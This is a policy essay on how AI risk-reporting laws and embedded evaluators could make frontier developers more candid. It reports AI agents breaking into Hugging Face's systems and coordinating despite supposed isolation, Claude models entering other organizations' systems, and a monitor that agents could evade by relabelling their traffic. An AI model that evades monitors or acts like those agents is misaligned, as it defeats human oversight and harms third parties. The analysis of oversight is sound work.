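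California was the first American state to pass a frontier AI law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

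| Report | Who reads it | What the developer may leave out | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | AI Office | Only what national security law requires | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU public summary | Public | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Same |
| Transparency report in California and New York | Public | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million; in New York, $3 million for later violations |
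| California summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Whatever doesn't fit in a summary | $1 million |
| New York summary of risks from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Whatever doesn't fit in a summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois summary of risks from internal use | The state's emergency management agency | Whatever doesn't fit in a summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
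| Voluntary risk report | Public | Anything | None for leaving it out; California and New York can fine false statements |

Under the American laws, developers report to the public on models they release and to officials on models they use in-house. An unreleased model could be more dangerous than a released one, since it may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The reports cover catastrophic risks, which California and New York define as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

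### What the AI Office reads

The EU model report is the most demanding of these documents. A developer must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, then describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, much as an insurer does in a reverse stress test. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and explain how it decided to go ahead, so a general claim to have robust mitigations would not meet any of these requirements.

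Developers must also include in the report at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers gave the model and what it produced, for every relevant evaluation. Random selection stops developers from picking only reassuring examples, provided they follow the rule. But if a model did something alarming in 5% of runs, all five samples would look harmless about 77% of the time, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. It can ask for more, but it has to suspect something first. The Code also requires developers to include any other sample that matters for understanding a risk, which depends on their candor.

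Some requirements are meant to prevent boilerplate. Each update must include a log of what changed and why, much like the tracked changes that the IAIS recommends for insurers. The developer must revise the report when a near miss, a new tool or a better testing method undermines its reasoning. For its most capable models, the developer normally has to send a new version every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

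The AI Office may receive this information too late to influence a release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the rest. The developer therefore writes its justification after it has decided to release the model, and probably after it has announced a date. An admission would be easier to make earlier, while the company could still change its plans, because at this point it would raise the question of why the company released the model.

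In one respect the AI Office is better placed than anyone else to test whether confidentiality produces candor, because it will hold a private report and can read the public system card that the same company wrote for the same model at about the same time. The published reviews of insurers and banks lack this comparison. Outsiders can't make it, because the Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as" it helps to assess or reduce the risks, and the AI Act protects what developers send in confidence. Not every pair of documents will differ, since the Code lets a developer meet its duty by sending the AI Office a link to a public page.

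### What American officials read

A large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The act doesn't require the developer to state its methods and assumptions, as the ORSA rules do, so a two-page summary of a 200-page assessment might well comply.

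The phrase "any assessment" creates a more serious weakness, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. Leitner and Yilmaz described the same problem in banks. California limits the problem by requiring each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses risks from internal use, and by fining developers that break their own frameworks. But the developer writes the framework, so it could promise in general terms to do an assessment twice a year and keep that promise without learning much.

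The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to make a developer change a model, delay a release or do the equivalent of holding more capital, so the office is not a supervisor like the ECB or the PRA. It resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots in this respect, but California offers developers no waiver of penalties. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know their contents. However, unlike the model law on American insurers' ORSA reports, the act has no clause shielding the summaries from subpoenas.

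The officials who read the summaries in New York are more like supervisors. The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers and so has experience with confidential self-assessments. Developers need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office can also issue rules, so it could in principle specify what a summary must contain. But New York offers developers less protection from enforcement. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer, so a cautious lawyer would review a draft summary with that possibility in mind.

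The New York bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public disclosure the reports on internal use that developers make under section 1421, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and another clause separately protects reports that the office passes to other agencies. Still, a firm that wanted certainty before writing something damaging might wait for the state to correct the mistake.

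In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, and developers must report serious incidents to both that agency and the attorney general, who enforces the law, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the legislature also exempted some of the information from the state's freedom of information law.

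Illinois differs most from the other states in requiring an outside audit. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement does not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Before the governor signed the bill, Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the version the legislature passed would give state officials copies of the audit reports and the public redacted copies.

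### What a false statement costs

California and New York prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban covers confidential summaries, required public reports and, on a plain reading, voluntary reports and press interviews. The fines for lying to officials in private are no lower than those for lying to the public, so they couldn't explain why a developer might be more candid with one audience than the other.

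The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong, and without it lawyers would probably remove anything definite from the reports. But the exemption also makes a developer safer if nobody has written down what its staff suspected. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but California's fines apply only to large ones.

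These fines are small for such companies. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Suppose its staff discover that a safeguard on an internal model doesn't work, and that admitting this would lead to a pause costing, say, $50 million. If the developer hides the problem and officials find out, it still pays for the pause, plus the largest fine available.

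| Where the developer reports | Largest fine | It admits the problem if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| California | $1 million | 98% |
| New York, repeat violation, original penalty | $30 million | 63% |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 94% |
| European Union | $300 million | 14% |

New York's legislators cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum also started at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

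These thresholds overstate the incentive to lie in some ways. One concealment might count as several violations, and a developer that officials caught lying about mass casualties would lose customers, staff and political goodwill worth far more than any fine. Admission may also cost much less than $50 million, because the state officials who read the summaries cannot order a pause. If admission cost $100,000 in lawyers' time and meetings, California's fine would be enough to deter lying whenever the chance of discovery was above 9%.

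The European fine is large enough to matter, but it is harder to apply to a misleading report than it looks. The European Commission's *Article 101* places the clause on "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information alongside the duty to answer the Commission's requests. If a developer misled the AI Office in a report under the voluntary Code, the Commission could probably fine it only if it had breached the AI Act itself. The Commission would also have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

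In either place, the chance of discovery depends heavily on the developer's own staff. If employees who work on serious safety risks tell the attorney general or federal officials about a specific and substantial danger, California bars developers from punishing them. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A confidential report has fewer outside readers who might spot an error, so these employees matter more for it than for a system card.

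### What developers admit in public

Nobody outside government can apply the five signs of candor to the confidential reports. The public reports from 2026 contain some striking statements. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

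The statement is specific about who would benefit, and few companies say anything like it about a product. The admission is ambiguous, though, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which can attract customers and investors. Admitting that a safeguard failed or that a test was badly designed has no such advantage, so it is better evidence of candor. The reassuring judgment about the threshold is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, since Anthropic set the threshold and judged which side of it the model fell on. Westpac's 2018 report paired admissions with reassurance in the same way.

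OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an assessment more closely tied to decisions. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest on its own scale. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until late August. Such delays put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. But OpenAI took these steps after its agents had broken into another company's systems and the public knew about it, so, like Westpac in 2020, it had less to hide.

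Outsiders have been able to check one of OpenAI's accounts in some depth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its August report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR's figures are specific and embarrassing, and OpenAI must have given it considerable access to obtain them. The case supports the view that checking produces candor, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would have written if METR hadn't been reading the same records.

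### When an AI agent enters someone else's system

Incidents give the best chance to compare private and public disclosure because they have dates. The rules for reporting them differ in their deadlines and, more importantly, in what counts as a reportable incident.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
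| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In Europe, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in the incident. To make developers more willing to report, the Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. An analysis of the causes can follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

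California's definition is much narrower. A critical safety incident can be injury or death from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), injury or death from loss of control, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if that happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York uses nearly the same words. An agent that broke into a company's computers and injured nobody would have to fit the description of deception to count, and a developer's lawyers would have plenty of room to dispute that it did. An earlier public warning of this kind would therefore usually have to come from the victim or voluntarily from the developer.

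The public learned about the two best-documented incidents of 2026 in different ways. The dates for one come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and those for the other from Anadolu Agency's July report on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it first | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 3 days |
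| Claude models enter three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The attack on Hugging Face was public news four days before OpenAI concluded, on July 20, that its agents were probably responsible. A confidential report from OpenAI, however candid, would therefore have come too late to warn anyone. If the Code covered the models involved, OpenAI's first report to the AI Office was due by July 25, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has to publish it. In California, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident at all.

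Anthropic's case looks more like a test of candor, since the company itself made the incidents public. Its admission gave readers specific new facts about its own mistakes, but came months after the earliest test. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches late, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may have known for some time and waited. The date a developer first knew of an event matters more for candor than the date of the event, but is usually the hardest for outsiders to establish.

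A confidential channel could have brought an earlier admission in that case, if Anthropic knew before July and told an official. The public has no way to find out, and reports under the state laws will reveal little. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, using anonymized, combined information. It doesn't have to describe the quality of the risk summaries, so Californians may never get even the kind of criticism that BaFin and the Isle of Man FSA published about insurers. New York's office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models in its yearly report, but the first one isn't due until 2028. With only a handful of developers to report on, it would also struggle to describe a revealing admission without identifying the company that made it.

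## What could make AI developers' risk reports more candid

The state officials who receive developers' risk summaries can't inspect the companies, and the EU's AI Office reads a report only after the developer has decided to release the model. Some proposed remedies use outside reviewers, whistleblowers or later scoring to make it more likely that someone will notice an omission. Others, including leniency and confidentiality, make an honest admission less damaging to the developer.

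### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment lets outsiders compare what a developer reports with what its systems and staff do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and hide it from the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of learning of it.

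Nobody had known about some of these flaws, so even a perfectly candid report by Anthropic would have left them out.

In the other assessment, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agreement let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, so the detail in the published report depended on OpenAI's consent.

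In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

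| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI must approve staff first, or join in before a conversation gets into substance |
| Publishing | Needs no approval | Two reports, but what staff said needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
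| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Their nature, and whether it agrees with them | How they affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), the source for Apollo's terms, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thinks the program falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Other critics agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such reviews yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

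The rule about employees matters most for candor. A statement from an engineer such as "we knew about this in June" can help show whether OpenAI concealed a problem or didn't know about it, but OpenAI can decline to confirm the statement. Apollo may then report the refusal, which should embarrass OpenAI if it happens often, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

### How much the evaluators should publish

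Charnock and colleagues set out a range of options for publication.

| What evaluators publish | What outsiders can judge | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that a review took place | Nothing | Lowest |
| The purpose and dates of the review | Only that it happened, which some readers may take for a good result | Low |
| A summary of the scope, access, findings and recommendations | The conclusions, but not the evidence | Moderate |
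| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Highest |

Developers can refuse to host evaluators if they dislike the publication terms. Keeping all findings secret would probably persuade the most developers to take part, and they could still fix the problems evaluators found. But the public couldn't press a developer that ignored the findings to act on them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

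They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. Such a clause might protect a developer less than it seems to, because readers who know of a review but see no report can suspect the worst, as investors do when a seller stays silent. The inference is weaker if the developer can plausibly say it withheld the report for security reasons, and it fails for narrow reviews that routinely need permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and that those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

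Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that the trade-off isn't always severe, since the company gave up its veto even though no law required it to. But public alarm was high that year, and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents of its own. A developer with no recent scandal might see less reason to agree.

Evaluators can also make a company less candid internally. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't see. Lawyers may also object to sharing documents, because a court could later order the evaluator to produce them. In 2020, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

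The evaluators may also grow too close to the developer. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should review the findings from time to time. That could be difficult at Anthropic because, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

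### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under Illinois's audit rule, each developer will hire its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to soften its findings. Press reports accused EY of doing something similar at National Australia Bank.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. Factories there had been hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Auditing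 an AI developer also takes more judgment than measuring pollution, which makes a second team's checks harder to interpret.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators approve the auditors who look for misreporting. Charnock and colleagues would bar evaluators from having significant commercial ties to a developer or taking payments that depend on the result. Funding from sources other than developers would make it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 for risk assessments, incident investigations and other work, although how independent that makes it depends on who the donors are.

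Britain's financial regulators have a stronger tool. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, they can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The firm under review pays for it, and the regulator sets the questions and either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's choice.

AI regulators could discourage boilerplate if they had the power to order outside reviews at a developer's expense. For example, a developer that called its monitoring "robust" without giving a catch rate might have to pay outsiders to test the monitor for several weeks. Developers would soon learn that vague reports cost them more than specific ones. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power, letting it appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has supplied too little information.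 None of the American state laws seems to give officials the same power over developers.

A regulator has to suspect something before ordering a review, and a well-written report that leaves out one failed test gives no reason for suspicion. Regulators could order some reviews at random, as food and drug inspectors arrive unannounced, but Charnock and colleagues point out that developers would need time to vet reviewers and arrange secure access. Few organizations are qualified to do the reviews, and some of them already work for the developers.

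### Whistleblowers, leniency and signatures

Employees can often prove that managers knew about something a report leaves out. California and the EU already protect some employee whistleblowers, so the newer proposals concern outsiders. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to go to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or from their own employer. They also want confidentiality agreements to make an exception for this.

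Regulators could also pay whistleblowers. The US securities regulator pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same percentages wouldn't tempt many people under California's AI law, where 30% of the largest fine is $300,000, possibly less than an engineer at one of these companies earns in a year. But whistleblowing could make people inside the firm less candid, because managers who expect colleagues to pass on their messages may stop writing down their doubts. Charnock and colleagues admit that it is hard to say which information evaluators should be free to disclose.

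Leniency could make developers more candid by reducing the legal risk of reporting. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbor that would protect developers from liability arising from what they report, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also suggest that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in installments as long as they report in good faith. The regulator wouldn't have to sue for the money because it would already hold it, but someone would still have to decide what counts as good faith.

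Evidence from environmental and aviation programs suggests how to limit leniency. Companies that reported to the EPA mostly admitted paperwork violations, and Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft after it had admitted the problem. An AI regulator could therefore waive penalties only for a developer that reports a significant problem within, say, 15 days, stops the risky activity and has caused no serious harm.

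Kolt and colleagues raise the harder objection that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter developers from testing rigorously, much as the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's example avoids building a precise model. Leniency helps only with results that exist, so a regulator also has to require certain tests or let outsiders run them.

An executive who signed the report would have something personal to lose. Since 2002 American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. Executives in that position ask subordinates to confirm their own sections in writing, which leaves a record of who knew what. Charnock and colleagues propose a weaker measure, in which each developer would make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable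 for reviewing evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

Signing can also make a report worse. An executive who faces prison for a false statement will prefer statements too vague to be false, such as "we continue to strengthen our safeguards". The signature should therefore cover a list of specific facts, including how many safeguard tests the developer ran and how many it failed. It should also cover the whole document, since some signatures the ECB found on banks' capital statements seemed to apply to only one paragraph.

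### A private report, a public summary and a reader of both

A developer could send its full risk report to the regulator in confidence, publish a summary, and let an outsider read both and say publicly whether they match. The outsider would keep the private details confidential but could expose a developer that told the public one thing and its regulator another.

METR has already used confidential material to review Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to support one review, according to METR (2025). For the next review, of a report on whether the Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its *Updated Review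 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

This method checks whether the two versions match, so it would miss a failure that both leave out. METR's questions and interviews go beyond the text, which partly solves this problem. Anthropic also chose its own reviewer. A regulator could require every developer to use a reviewer, which would stop a company from dropping one that found too many problems.

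The method is also the best way to see how confidentiality is useful. Suppose METR had found the labeling flaw before Anthropic could fix it. Here are three invented versions of what a company might write.

A developer could report privately that agents can escape its monitor by changing the setting that names their source, and that 30 of 100 agents did so in tests. Its public report could say that a labeling error let 30 of 100 test agents escape the monitor, that the developer will fix the error by May 1, and that staff will review the agents' work until then. A vaguer public report might say only that the developer regularly tests its monitoring and has identified opportunities to improve it.

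An attacker or a misbehaving model could use the private version of a risk report to evade a flawed monitor, so the developer has a good reason to keep that version secret until it fixes the flaw. The same applies to other unfixed security weaknesses and to test results that would help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't report these privately might not write them down at all.

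Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds commercially sensitive information, such as how much computing power the company uses in training. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep this private. If a company revealed it had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might hurry to do the same.

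But nobody can use the number 30, the date or the fact that staff are reviewing the work to attack a company. When a developer withholds these from the public for security reasons, confidentiality protects its reputation. That may still encourage it to admit problems to the regulator, as one would expect from Prescott's argument, but nobody else can notice when the private version is as vague as the public one. The same goes for a developer's reasons for judging a risk acceptable and the names of those who decided.

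### Scoring past reports

Bank supervisors compare each bank's value-at-risk estimates with its later losses. AI regulators could score risk reports in a similar way, because the AI Office and the American state offices will receive both the reports and notices of serious incidents.

Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches at least 95% of unauthorized actions by its agents. Over the next year, investigators document 40 such actions and find that the monitor missed ten of them. A monitor that good would be expected to miss about two, and the chance that it would miss ten or more is below one in 10,000, so the regulator can conclude that the reported figure was wrong. If internal records show that staff knew the figure was wrong, the developer concealed the monitor's true performance.

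Developers can avoid being scored by making only claims that are too vague to score. The regulator therefore has to treat a vague statement about an important safeguard as a failure, which is crude but gives developers a reason to be specific. Counting incidents is a bigger problem. Investigators are least likely to find the actions that the monitor missed, so bad monitors would score too well. A developer that searches hard for its own incidents would also look worse than one that doesn't search. Catastrophes, which matter most, are too rare to score.

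Lawsuits may supply some of the missing information. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, readers of the court record could compare what staff knew on a given date with what OpenAI had told the public.

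### Whether regulators could find an omission

Most of these remedies need officials who can tell when a report leaves something out. Kolt and colleagues say that an office receiving such reports needs secure systems, technical expertise, legal authority and independence from the industry, and that governments will have to develop this combination. The offices that receive the American summaries mostly handle emergencies or regulate banks and insurers.

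At one item a minute, an official would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read the agents' messages and files from the Hugging Face attack alone. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His comparison with the teams of examiners at large banks is fair, though METR's lone researcher found flaws in three weeks by concentrating on one system.

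Officials can make omissions easier to see, without reading everything, by asking every developer the same questions. A missing answer is then obvious, and officials can compare developers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues list questions that every developer could answer, such as how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. METR used a detailed questionnaire with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and learned things that the companies' public documents didn't contain. Firms may still fill in every box with bland text, as insurers' risk officers said happens with the ORSA, so it helps to ask for numbers.

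Regulators could also learn about risks from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if the developer and its board fail to act. They expect this to make some developers less willing to host evaluators, and they doubt that it can be arranged easily while the assessments are voluntary. A government that wanted this arrangement could make the assessments compulsory.

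### One failed test under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer tests the monitor on its internal agents, and 30 of 100 test agents escape it. The developer is about to start a large project that relies on its internal agents. If it reports the failure, it has to pause the project and repair the monitor, which costs $20 million. If the public learns of the failure, lost customers and lawsuits cost another $30 million. If the developer hides the failure and someone exposes it, the developer pays both amounts plus a $1 million fine. These figures are invented.

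Under the first set of rules, the developer sends a private summary to a small state office. Under the second, it publishes its report, and outsiders can judge it only by its text. Under the third, evaluators work inside the company, and the regulator lets a developer that reports promptly continue its work while human staff watch the agents, which cuts the cost of delay and repairs to $8 million. The public summary gives the number of escapes but no technical detail. The cost of bad publicity is limited to $10 million because the company can announce a repair at the same time.

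| Millions of dollars | Private summary | Public report | Evaluators, leniency and a checked summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of admitting | 20 | 50 | 18 |
| Cost if someone exposes the concealment | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Chance of exposure | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Average cost of hiding | 2.6 | 5.1 | 40.8 |
| What the developer does | Hides it | Hides it | Admits it |
| Chance of exposure needed for an admission | 39% | 98% | 35% |

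The private summary and the combined rules need about the same chance of exposure to produce an admission, but the combined rules make exposure likely because they put evaluators inside the company. If OpenAI-style limits on access to staff and messages cut that chance from 80% to 30%, hiding the failure would cost $15.3 million on average, and the developer would hide it. Raising the fine to $100 million wouldn't produce an admission under the private summary, because the developer would need to expect at least a 13% chance of exposure, and with the small office the chance is 5%.

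Confidentiality still has some effect. If the evaluators and the regulator learned of the failure but the public summary left it out, admitting it would cost $8 million, and a 16% chance of exposure would be enough to make admitting it worthwhile. So a developer that put its chance of exposure between 16% and 35% would admit the failure only if the public summary left it out, and the public would then never hear about the 30 agents.

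The example assumes that the developer ran the test. If evaluators can test the monitor themselves, as METR did at Anthropic, the developer can't avoid a result by not running the test.
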